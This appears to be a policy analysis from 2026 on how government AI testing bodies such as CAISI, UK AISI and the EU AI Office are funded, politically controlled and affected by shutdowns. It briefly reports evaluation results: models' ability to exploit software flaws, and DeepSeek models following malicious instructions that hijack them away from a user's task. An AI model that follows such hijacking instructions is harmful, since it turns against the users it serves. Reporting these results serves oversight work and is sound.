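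The risk of relying on goodwill became clearer in September. The White House asked leading American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recounted. The request may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had a secure budget throughout, but it could not test the new models without access to them.

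### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission's technology department and, unlike UK AISI, has no separate budget. The Commission pays the Office's permanent officials from the EU's administrative budget, as it does its other officials. For technical work, the Office can draw on EU spending programs, mainly Digital Europe, which supports the development and use of digital technology. In May 2024 the Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff. In 2025 it offered about €9 million to outside contractors to help assess dangers from general-purpose models, including their possible use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Commission also charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee, but that pays for supervision under a different law.

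The EU sets limits for broad categories of spending in a seven-year budget, the multiannual financial framework. The current one runs from 2021 to 2027. Within those limits, the member states' governments and the European Parliament agree a budget each year. If they miss the January 1 deadline, EU treaties let the Commission spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. If governments cannot agree on the next seven-year framework, the limits for the last year of the old one stay in force. These rules work much like an American continuing resolution, except that they take effect automatically. A dispute can therefore hold the Office to an old budget, but it doesn't force the staff to stop work.

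The Commission proposed the next framework in July 2025. It would provide nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034 and merge Digital Europe with programs for areas such as clean technology, health, defense and space into a European Competitiveness Fund. Governments must approve the framework unanimously, and the Parliament must consent. A larger fund could make it easier to increase spending on AI testing, but that work would compete with a wider range of industrial projects. Since the Office also promotes AI development in Europe, its managers already have to balance encouraging the industry with supervising it.

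The EU AI Office has a stronger legal position than UK AISI. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission created the Office by its own decision and could reorganize or abolish it, but it would still have to enforce the act. The act sets no minimum number of staff for enforcement, so a future Commission could still weaken it by leaving posts empty.

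### Smaller institutes

Canada and Australia made multi-year commitments to much smaller bodies. The Canadian government announced C$50 million over five years in April 2024 and opened its institute inside its industry department that November. Australia provided A$29.9 million over four years for an institute that it announced in November 2025. These sums average C$10 million and about A$7.5 million a year, both less than the US center's $10 million when converted to US dollars.

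South Korea placed its institute in a state-funded research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The initial plan was for a budget of 10 billion to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for a national AI safety institute, which gives the Korean body a legal basis that UK AISI still lacks.

With a fixed-term grant, uncertainty about funding returns as the end approaches. Canada's five-year funding began in fiscal 2024–25, so it ends in March 2029 unless the government renews it. Someone who joins the Canadian institute in 2028 will have no more assurance about the following year's budget than a new employee of the US center has today.

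## Political control of bodies paid from public budgets

In 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department changed who led the US center's staff, whom they answered to and what they could publish, all without cutting the center's appropriation. With a longer budget, staff would have known how long their jobs were likely to last, but it would not have settled these other matters.

### April to October 2026

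In April, Collin Burns lasted four days as the center's new director. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had chosen to go another way. The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

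In May the department announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allowed the center to evaluate models before and after release, Axios reported. Later that month the department removed the section describing them from its website without explanation, so the public lost an official description of what the companies had agreed to. The removal did not necessarily end the agreements, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

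Besides the voluntary access framework, Trump's June 2 executive order on AI directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center would continue testing models internally and working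 with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work the center was already doing.

Republican senator Ted Budd soon objected. He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that the center's public findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them.

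Fall resigned in July, three months after he started. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to MeriTalk, but Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. He had been director for less than a month, having been sworn in on June 30, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). In November the center still had no permanent director.

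On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. He gave the secretary until September 1 to reply. Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but public accounts support this only for Burns.

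In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where Kratsios and Cairncross would supervise them. Cairncross had helped to stop the officials' reports. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November center officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

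### What the June order stopped

NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models from after the June order: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The Associated Press's November report that the center had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. Since its latest name change, the center has also published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. Its draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model, is out for comment.

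The list has no comparable report on an American model after June and very few from before. The evaluations listed from the CAISI period before June were of DeepSeek's models, and the joint pre-release test with the British institute took place when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. The June order may therefore have blocked planned reports rather than ended a steady supply of them, but outsiders cannot tell how many reports went unpublished.

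American models still appear in CAISI's reports as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities. The government therefore published a measure of how well Mythos could attack software weeks after officials had reportedly stopped such reports for fear of misuse. Their concern may have been narrower, such as revealing test methods or weaknesses that a developer had not yet fixed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI, so the scope of the order remains unclear.

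There is no sign that the published numbers are wrong. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. British evaluators co-signed that result. The GLM-5.2 report also contains findings that a propagandist would have left out, for example that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. But if officials release detailed reports on Chinese models and hold back those on American ones, readers will get a distorted picture even when every figure is accurate.

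The White House's AI Action Plan told the center to study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that the center's latest evaluations had dropped the subject, and the 21-page GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. This omission is harder to explain on security grounds, because knowing that a model repeats propaganda would not help anybody break into a network. The staff may have run out of time, since the report came out about a month after the model did.

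The GLM-5.2 report also shows how little an outsider can learn about clearance. Its cover is dated July 8, but NIST (2026) released it on July 17, and the text gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone was still editing it nine days after the cover date. An outsider can't tell from the document whether this was a routine update or a political review.

### Closer to the president

ABC News reported that critics of the October plan fear the executive is politicizing technical judgements, and that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. What happened in June is more reasonably described as muting, although the reported motive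 was security.

Others expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. They have a point about prominence, because an evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions and still be ignored. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer described the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall was briefed on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but his evaluators had little influence on the decision. They also had only a marginal role in the government's deliberations over whether to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

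There is less evidence so far for the argument about money. The administration asked Congress to nearly triple the center's budget months before the October plan, and Congress has not yet provided the increase.

The director of an evaluation body can have access to the president without being controlled by his advisers. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a law that would make the center's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director would have a direct line to the national security adviser and could call emergency meetings of senior officials. The director could give the president a warning that his staff would rather he did not hear. Under the October plan, those staff would supervise the director and could block the warning.

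### How much of this was about money

Between April and October, officials dismissed a director, edited a website, stopped reports and planned new reporting lines. None of these actions involved the center's budget, and the administration was asking for more money for the center at the time. The Commerce Department could have done the same things if AI companies had paid for the center through fees, or if Congress had funded it five years in advance, as long as the center remained an office inside the department. This power belongs to whoever appoints the director and approves the publications, whatever the source of funding.

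The center's funding has a ceiling but no minimum, which left it with fewer defenses. A director who resisted an instruction would know, without being told, that the same department could lawfully allocate less the next year. There is no public evidence that anyone made such a threat. The center's small size also left it vulnerable, since moving out three senior officials takes away a large part of its leadership.

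The center's underlying weakness is that it has no legal duties of its own, and a larger budget would not have fixed that. No law required it to publish, so officials who told it to stop were not telling it to break one. Transformer similarly argued that even British levels of funding might not give the center enough authority to do its job.

UK AISI's legal position is as weak as the US center's. Taxpayers fund it, no statute protects it, and since its move from the science department in 2026 it has belonged to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. For a time its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Ministers could order it to stop publishing reports, yet it still publishes them, and the government itself released the institute's November warning to the prime minister. Transformer noted that the documents published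 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and the US center with finding none.

Some of this difference comes from resources, since UK AISI has more than three times the staff. The companies also choose what to publish, so the US center may have found problems that they left out. But neither staffing nor a multi-year budget explains why the British government lets its evaluators report on American models and the US government does not. Part of the reason may be that a report that embarrasses a leading developer does little damage to British industry, since these developers are foreign companies, apart from Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. A future prime minister who wanted to protect a major British developer might restrict such reports, and British law would not prevent it.

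### Protections that are not about money

A founding statute would make it harder to abolish the center or rewrite its purpose. Lutnick was able to "re-establish" it in 2025 by announcement. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), proposed by California Democrat Ted Lieu, says that NIST's director "shall establish" the center, but this duty applies only if Congress provides money, and it expires after six years. The bill also lists evaluating AI systems among the activities that the center "may" carry out, so a director could obey the law without the center testing any frontier models. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would also give the center a basis in law, which Transformer judged would help to insulate it from political influence and attract staff who want stability.

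A fixed term for the director is the safeguard most relevant to what happened to Burns, but it would help only if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. The Trump administration has fought such limits at other agencies in court. Lieu's bill sets no fixed term and makes NIST's director the head of the center unless he designates someone else. That would make Raman's temporary double role the normal arrangement, and a designee would have no more job security than Burns had.

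Lieu's bill also does not require the center to publish its evaluations. NIST's director would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and measures of success, but could do so without releasing any test results. The bill does require the center to follow federal rules on scientific integrity, with a confidential and anonymous way to report violations. An employee could use it to report a superior who changed a finding, but it would be less useful against an open order to publish nothing.

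Transformer's description of the AI Security and Innovation Act and of the draft Great American AI Act mentions neither a fixed term nor a duty to publish. Any such duty would need an exception for dangerous details, and it would matter who decides what the exception covers. If the NSA's director or a White House official made that decision alone, an order like the one in June could be issued again under the new law. A stronger duty would require a public summary of each evaluation by a deadline and disclosure of the withheld parts to congressional committees, which could judge whether the secrecy was justified.

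The biggest change the bills consider is moving the center out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act would place it elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license the independent organizations that audit AI developers. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving it to another Commerce office or making it a standalone agency within the department. Some members of Congress have also discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger.

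Moving the center might bring more money or better computers, but it would do little to reduce political control, because the president appoints the head of each of these departments and can dismiss them. Leaving NIST could even expose the center to more political control, because it would lose the technical agency that now stands between it and the commerce secretary. None of the three bills would put the center outside the cabinet departments.

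## Shutdown law: who may keep working, and what excepted status gives

The president's appointees also decide how much of the US center may keep working when its appropriation runs out. If Congress lets the current stopgap expire, the lapse will be the third of the year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects another stopgap lasting until February or March. Without one, a law with roots in 1870 will determine which of the center's staff may keep working.

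### The Antideficiency Act

Congress wrote the first parts of the Antideficiency Act because agencies kept spending a year's money early and then asking for more. Two of its provisions now cause shutdowns. Section 1341 of title 31 of the U.S. Code bars federal employees from committing the government to a payment "before an appropriation is made unless authorized by law". Letting employees work is such a commitment, because they are owed pay for that work. Section 1342 bars agencies from getting around this by accepting voluntary work, except in "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". An official who breaks these rules can lose their job, and a willful violation can bring a fine and up to two years in prison.

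For more than a century, agencies did not read the act as an order to close when their funding lapsed. They put off hiring and nonemergency travel, kept most people at work, and usually got Congress's approval afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1980, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that an agency without an appropriation had to send its staff home, though he did not believe Congress wanted this. Less than two months later, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti agreed that agencies had to stop all work except what was needed to close down in an orderly way.

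Civiletti had not yet considered what should happen if Congress failed to fund the government as a whole, so the Justice Department issued a longer opinion in January 1981. It allowed emergency work if the work had a "reasonable and articulable connection" to the safety of life or the protection of property, and if delaying it was reasonably likely to compromise either one "in some degree". Congress worried that agencies would interpret this too broadly, so in 1990 it added a sentence to section 1342 that excludes "ongoing, regular functions of government" unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property.

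Walter Dellinger, an assistant attorney general, tightened the test in the Justice Department's *Government Operations in the Event of a Lapse in Appropriations* (1995). He changed "in some degree" to "in some significant degree" and wrote that the threat must be near at hand. In his example, putting off maintenance of government vehicles makes them a little less safe, but a brief delay is not an emergency.

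The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns these opinions into instructions for agencies in section 124 of its Circular A-11. Besides emergencies, OMB's *Agency Operations in the Absence of Appropriations* (2025) lists three grounds for working without an appropriation: a statute or court order expressly allows the work, another lawful activity could not continue without it, or the president needs it to carry out his constitutional duties. Work done on any of these grounds is excepted.

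### What excepted staff can and cannot do

| Status in a lapse | May work? | Paid when? | May buy things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furloughed (sent home) | No | After funding returns | No |
| Excepted | Yes, on the excepted task | After funding returns | Only what the task needs, and suppliers wait for payment |
| Exempt | Yes | On the normal payday | Yes, within the purpose of the money that remains |

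One agency can have people in all three groups. The Federal Communications Commission's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriation* (2025) listed 1,288 employees. Of these, 123 were exempt because their pay came from money other than annual appropriations, and the agency planned to keep 108 at work to protect life and property.

Excepted status in a shutdown is different from the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs, including most government lawyers' posts, that agencies can fill outside the usual competitive hiring process. An evaluation body might use the excepted service to recruit AI experts faster, but those experts would still be furloughed in a funding lapse unless their work is excepted or exempt. The type of appointment can affect how somebody challenges a furlough. For example, the Commerce Department (2025) told career senior executives in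 its furlough letter that they could appeal to the federal board that hears employment disputes.

Excepted employees must work without knowing when they will be paid. A 2019 law requires the government to pay them at "the earliest date possible" after the lapse, but only once Congress has passed the appropriations that end it. The 2025 shutdown lasted 42 full days. The law also requires back pay for furloughed staff, but President Trump threatened in October 2025 to withhold it. Milliken (2025) reported in *Policy primer* that the government's personnel office then changed its guidance to guarantee back pay only to people whom agencies had required to work. The text of the law does not make that distinction.

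Excepted status also lets a testing team buy very little. The executive branch reads the emergency exception as covering purchases that staff need to deal with the emergency, so a team testing a dangerous model could order extra cloud computing for that test. OMB's rules let an agency commit to the purchase but not pay for it, so the cloud company would have to trust Congress to provide the money later. The team could not use the exception to buy computers for next year's tests, hire another evaluator or attend a conference.

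A computing contract that NIST signed and funded before the lapse is easier to keep, because the agency may still pay for it from the earlier appropriation. But the contract also needs staff to supervise it, and under the Commerce Department's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2021), staff would stop technical oversight of contracts that did not support excepted work.

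### Applying the test to an evaluation body

Urgent testing of a model suspected of enabling attacks has the best claim to excepted status. Suppose a developer tells the center that a model already on the market may help criminals disable hospital networks. The connection to human life is clear, and the threat is near because people are already using the model. The claim would be stronger still if the developer were waiting for the test before restricting the model, or if security agencies needed the result to warn hospitals. The center cannot restrict a model itself, so a lawyer might object that delaying its test endangers nobody, and the center would need to show who would act on the finding.

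Financial crime would be harder to fit into the exception, because the Comptroller General interprets "property" to mean property that the government owns or is responsible for. Work on a model that helped thieves empty private bank accounts might not qualify on that ground, however large the losses.

The center might also rely on another agency's excepted status. If the National Security Agency's classified work on models' cyber abilities continued during a lapse, the Commerce Department could argue that the center's help must continue too. The executive branch has accepted this kind of reasoning. GAO rejected it in a dispute over fishing limits that the National Archives published during a lapse because another agency considered them urgent.

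Routine pre-release testing has a much weaker case for excepted status, since it looks like the ongoing, regular work that Congress excluded in 1990. The best argument for it is the comparison with air traffic controllers and meat inspectors, who keep working in a short lapse because administrations assume that private business will continue. AI companies will also keep releasing models, but they can lawfully release one that the center has never seen, whereas planes cannot fly safely without air traffic control and meat producers cannot sell uninspected meat. Because a release can go ahead without it, missing one test is closer to postponing maintenance on a government car.

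Making the tests compulsory would not be enough to keep the center's staff working during a shutdown, because a legal duty to perform a task does not by itself authorize an agency to perform it without money. The case for excepted status would be stronger if developers also had to wait for the results before releasing a model, since closing the center would then delay the industry's releases. Even so, the center's lawyers would have to show a threat to life or property, and commercial delay alone would not qualify.

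This distinction between urgent and routine work is a problem for AI testing because evaluators often learn that a model is dangerous by testing it. If routine tests stop, the suspicion that justifies an urgent test has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's staff, UK AISI or an actual attack. Federal cybersecurity has a similar weakness. Before the 2025 shutdown, CyberScoop reported that some security staff would probably keep working while vulnerability scans would freeze.

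A longer lapse might strengthen the case for routine tests. Dellinger left open how agencies should treat private activity in a long lapse, and OMB requires them to state in advance what will change after the first five days. By the fifth week, developers might have released several powerful models without a government test. The center could reasonably argue that the risk was no longer comparable to that of delaying routine maintenance, though it would still need to identify an imminent danger.

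Research on test methods has almost no case for excepted status, because a delay would make next year's evaluations worse without immediately threatening anyone. A researcher could still repair a test needed by the team doing urgent work, and a few people could probably stay to protect the center's computers and sensitive data. Zhang (2025), in *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown*, found that science agencies had planned similarly, stopping most of their own basic research but keeping some staff to maintain equipment.

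### Who decides, and why it matters for independence

Agency heads decide which work is excepted, in consultation with their general counsels. For the center, the commerce secretary decides in consultation with the department's lawyers. The department must write a plan stating how many people it will keep working and on what legal basis, and send it to OMB for review before publishing it. OMB and the Justice Department can also advise on how to interpret the act. The center's director can argue that a test should be excepted, but cannot keep unpaid volunteers working on it if the department decides it is not.

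The same officials who can block a report can therefore decide which evaluations continue during a shutdown. They could treat a test of a Chinese model as a matter of national security and send home the people testing an American one, and each decision might look defensible. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to the center, but the department has changed its reasons for continuing other work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Keep Tariff Probes Running Through Government Shutdown* (2025), the department's earlier plan relied on unexpired funds to keep investigating imports, while the 2025 plan relied on national security.

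Outside checks on these decisions are weak. GAO concluded in 2021 that the Internal Revenue Service had broken the Antideficiency Act by processing tax payments during an earlier funding lapse, and the agency did the same thing in 2025. The act's criminal penalties probably deter officials from working without approval more than they deter officials who follow the Justice Department's advice, since that department would have to prosecute.

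OMB can also use a lapse to pressure programs. In September 2025 it told agencies to consider dismissing staff whose programs had lost their funding, had no other source of money and were "not consistent with the president's priorities". OMB argued that the law no longer required agencies to carry out such programs. Unions disputed this in court, pointing out that a lapse does not repeal the statutes that create a program's duties. The center would have trouble using that argument because it has no statutory duties. It is safer for now because the administration wants to expand it, but that depends on the president's priorities staying the same.

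### Paying for work with money that has not lapsed

Exempt work can continue without proof of an emergency. An agency can pay for it with unspent money that Congress provided for several years ("multi-year" funds) or without a time limit ("no-year" funds). It can also use fees that the law lets it spend without a new appropriation.

The Commerce Department's 2025 shutdown plan, quoted in Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025), allowed certain activities of the center "funded through means other than annual appropriations" to continue while most NIST research stopped. The department did not identify the source of the money in that passage. One possible source is the center's Technology Modernization Fund loan. If that was the source, the center may have lost this way to keep working during a shutdown when the loan period ended in September 2026.

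A small reserve of carried-over NIST research money could also keep the center working through a shutdown. At $10 million a year, the center would have needed about $1.2 million to cover the 42-day lapse in 2025. With the requested $27 million, it would need about $3.1 million for a lapse of that length. NIST would have to set the money aside for the center beforehand, since its carryover into 2026 did not prevent most of its research from stopping. A reserve can also run out during a shutdown. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to work until it had used up its available funds and then furlough 1,837 people, keeping about 571, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NRC prepare for government shutdown* (2025).

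An agency can spend its remaining money only on the purpose for which Congress appropriated it, or on expenses reasonably necessary to that purpose. NIST's semiconductor researchers could work through the 2025 lapse with money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law supporting the chip industry, but the center could not simply use that money to test a chatbot.

The administration stretched these limits in 2025 when it used about $8 billion of military research money to pay troops. According to White House talking points, the appropriation for military pay had lapsed, so funds with a more general purpose could replace it. The Congressional Research Service described this reasoning as apparently new. If later administrations adopt it, they will have more freedom to fund evaluations they like and leave others unfunded.

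Fees can last longer than a reserve because companies keep paying them. The Commerce Department expected its Patent and Trademark Office to stay open in 2025 because fees fund it, and most of the immigration system continued for the same reason. The Commerce Department (2023) had also listed fee income among the resources that could keep parts of its bureaus, including NIST, running during a lapse in appropriations. The center charges no such fees. If Congress introduced them but made spending them depend on each year's appropriations act, the center might be unable to use them during a shutdown.

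### A standing appropriation

Congress could also pass an appropriation in advance that takes effect only when regular funding lapses. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, one of several such proposals in the current Congress, would fund every agency at the previous rate for two weeks, renewing the money every two weeks until Congress passed a funding bill. The Shutdown Fairness Act would cover the pay of employees and contractors but not other costs, so it would be less help to a team that also needs computing.

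A narrower version could fund only the center. Congress could add a clause to a bill such as the AI Security and Innovation Act that provided money during a lapse to finish evaluations already under way and start urgent ones. This would cost little, and the department's lawyers would no longer decide what counts as an emergency. Congress could also change the staff's legal status without providing money. In January 1996 it temporarily declared all federal employees to be doing emergency work, which let them return to work before regular funding resumed.

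The main drawback of a standing appropriation is that it makes it easier for Congress to delay passing a budget. Attorney General Civiletti defended a strict reading of the act because it protected Congress's power to decide what the government spends money on. A standing appropriation would weaken that power, and could hold a growing body like the center to last year's budget for as long as a deadlock lasted.

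## What shutdowns have done to testing and review bodies

When they lost their annual appropriations in the autumn of 2025, the FDA planned to keep 86 percent of its staff at work and NIST about a third. Both agencies were under the same law and had companies waiting for their work, but the FDA also had fee money left over from earlier years.

Four recent funding lapses allow such comparisons. Part of the government closed for 35 days from December 2018 to January 2019. Nearly all of it closed for 43 days starting October 1, 2025, counting the day the lapse ended. A third lapse began in January 2026, after Congress failed to pass six spending bills, and ended on February 3. The fourth, from February 14 to April 30, affected only the Department of Homeland Security, according to Trapnell.

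Some bodies avoided the 2026 lapses because they already had full-year funding. Trump had signed NIST's appropriation on January 23, so neither lapse affected the US center. HHS, the health department that includes the FDA, planned to send home 23,128 of its 74,210 employees, but the FDA operated normally because Congress had funded it through September.

### NIST and the US center

Friedman (2025), in *Shutdown plans*, reported that the Commerce Department's 2025 plan would keep 1,183 of NIST's 3,426 employees (34.5 percent) at work. The plan also allowed the center to continue work funded by money from other sources, but it is unclear how many additional people this covered. Many of the center's employees had lost their jobs earlier in the year, Axios noted, so it was already short of staff when the shutdown began.

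The center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, the last day of funding. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), this was the first time a government agency had comprehensively assessed DeepSeek's models against leading American ones. In the evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. If the work had taken a few days longer, the report might have had to wait until mid-November.

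NIST tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit voluntarily, and it publishes their scores. During the 2025 funding lapse, NIST suspended its face and iris tests, processed no submissions and answered no questions, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. Companies that had timed a product launch or sales campaign to new results had to do without those results.

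In most of the face tests, a company may submit a new algorithm only once every four months, so the closure took up about a third of a cycle. Some AI developers replace their models more often than that.

Other NIST programs stayed open, according to a notice on NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page. A program that accredits testing laboratories continued because it runs on money from outside the annual appropriation. The semiconductor program and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws, were legally excepted from the shutdown. Face recognition companies relied on NIST's tests too, but those tests had neither separate funding nor a legal exception.

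The lapse also delayed work that depended on outside experts. NIST postponed a workshop on cryptographic methods that split a secret key among several parties, tentatively to late January 2026. Regenscheid (2025) told participants in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* that the first deadline for proposals would also move, to January 12 at the earliest. Such delays hold up a standard that other people are waiting to use.

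Earlier lapses followed much the same pattern. The Department of Commerce (2018) planned to keep the vulnerability database and the national time service running during a lapse in January 2018 and to stop most NIST research. The technology publisher TechTarget reported that NIST's online resources were unavailable during the longer lapse that began that December.

### Layoffs during the lapse

In 2025 the administration also tried to dismiss some employees permanently. By mid-October agencies had sent layoff notices to more than 4,000 people. Two unions sued, and Judge Susan Illston ordered the government to stop the layoffs, according to one of the unions, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE).

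A White House budget office filing put layoffs at the Commerce Department at about 600, while a department official put them closer to 440 and could not explain the difference, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Fewer than 40 were at NIST, in a program that advises small manufacturers and another that helps businesses stay competitive. The president's budget had already proposed eliminating both programs. There were no reports of layoffs at the center, which the administration wanted for its own AI plans. This fits the budget office's instruction to look for programs outside the president's priorities.

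When Congress ended the lapse in November, its stopgap voided the layoffs that agencies had started between October 1 and November 12 and barred new ones until January 31, 2026 (OPM, *Reduction in Force Actions Affected by Continuing Appropriations Act 2026*). In September 2026 the administration rescinded the layoff policy itself in a settlement with unions (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*). A budget office could write a new policy, but staff at the center now have less reason to fear that a furlough will lead to dismissal.

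### The FDA: old applications moved, new ones waited

The FDA planned to keep 13,872 people at work in October 2025. Of these, 10,740 were exempt, mostly because fees or other unexpired money paid for them, and 3,132 were excepted, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

The FDA's 86 percent share in 2025 was higher than the 77 percent in a plan from before Trump's second term, but the earlier plan would have kept 15,223 people, 1,351 more than in 2025, BioPharma Dive reported. Rick Weissenstein, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, pointed out that job cuts early in the administration had removed many positions that fees did not fund. The share rose partly because people who would have been sent home in a lapse had already left. The number of exempt staff changed much less. An older HHS plan exempted 10,409 people, some of them because of emergency COVID-19 money.

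FDA reviewers could keep working on applications that companies had already filed, using fees left over from earlier years, known as a carryover balance. But the FDA may collect each year's fees only after Congress has passed an appropriation or a stopgap for that year. Without one, it could not accept any new application that required a fee, according to RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory affairs professionals.

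The effect was clearest for generic drugs. In October 2025 the FDA recorded only one new generic application, the first time that had ever happened, according to Lachman Consultants' *Thanksgiving Present First Monthly Generic Drug Report of FY 2026 Issued* (2025). The FDA said the company had already submitted that application in September, according to Lachman Consultants' *November 2025 Official OGD Stats Not Good News for ANDA Receipts* (2025).

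Reviewers meanwhile worked at about their usual pace. They sent companies 172 letters about problems in particular parts of pending applications, compared with a monthly average of 162 the year before. The FDA took 75 approval actions on generics in October and 84 in November, the highest monthly total since June, according to Lachman Consultants' *Unofficial November 2025 OGD Approval Actions* (2025). These counts include tentative approvals, which the FDA gives when a drug has passed review but cannot yet be sold.

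Lachman estimates that the shutdown delayed the earliest possible decision by at least a month and a half for companies that had planned to file in October. The full delay may have been longer, because applications that would have arrived over several weeks could now arrive together. Approval figures for October and November don't reflect this delay, because the FDA had received the applications it approved in those months long before the shutdown.

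On October 31, the FDA reminded companies that it could still accept submissions that required no fee, as long as carryover money covered the review. These included requests to begin human trials, changes to approved drugs, and applications for drugs for rare diseases, according to The Pharma Letter's *BRIEF—Non-fee FDA submissions update* (2025). The FDA would stop accepting them if the carryover money ran out. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *This week at the FDA* that this did not happen before Trump signed the stopgap on November 12, after which the agency could accept fee-paying applications again.

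The carryover balance helped only the parts of the FDA that companies pay for. Under the HHS plan, all tobacco regulation would continue in a lapse because fees pay for it. Reviews of whole blood, blood components for transfusion and antivenom would stop except in response to imminent threats. Blood reviews might matter more to hospital patients than the review of another generic drug, but no fees would keep the blood reviewers working during a lapse. Safety reviews of new animal feed ingredients would also stop, and programs without carryover money would have trouble hiring.

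The 2018–19 lapse had similar effects. The FDA continued to approve generics and changes to existing drugs, but it had not approved any applications for new drugs after four weeks, according to Citeline's *Shutdown Week Four*. Those weeks included Christmas and New Year, so they don't represent a normal month well. Companies also could not submit medical devices for review, and staff had to log the blocked submissions once the lapse ended. Reviewers then faced tighter deadlines and had less time for early meetings with companies, though Citeline's *Bumps In The Road As US FDA Tries To Catch Up* reported that nobody expected lasting delays. Generics applications did not pile up in large numbers, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Appears To Have Avoided Shutdown-Related ANDA Bolus*.

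An AI evaluation body with the same arrangement would fare worse than the FDA. The FDA had 1,300 generic drug applications in hand at the end of October 2025, enough to keep reviewers busy for months. An AI tester might have only a few models in hand, each needing a few weeks' work. It could finish those and still have money and staff, but it would not be allowed to accept new models while developers kept releasing them.

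### Nuclear agencies: reserves that ran out

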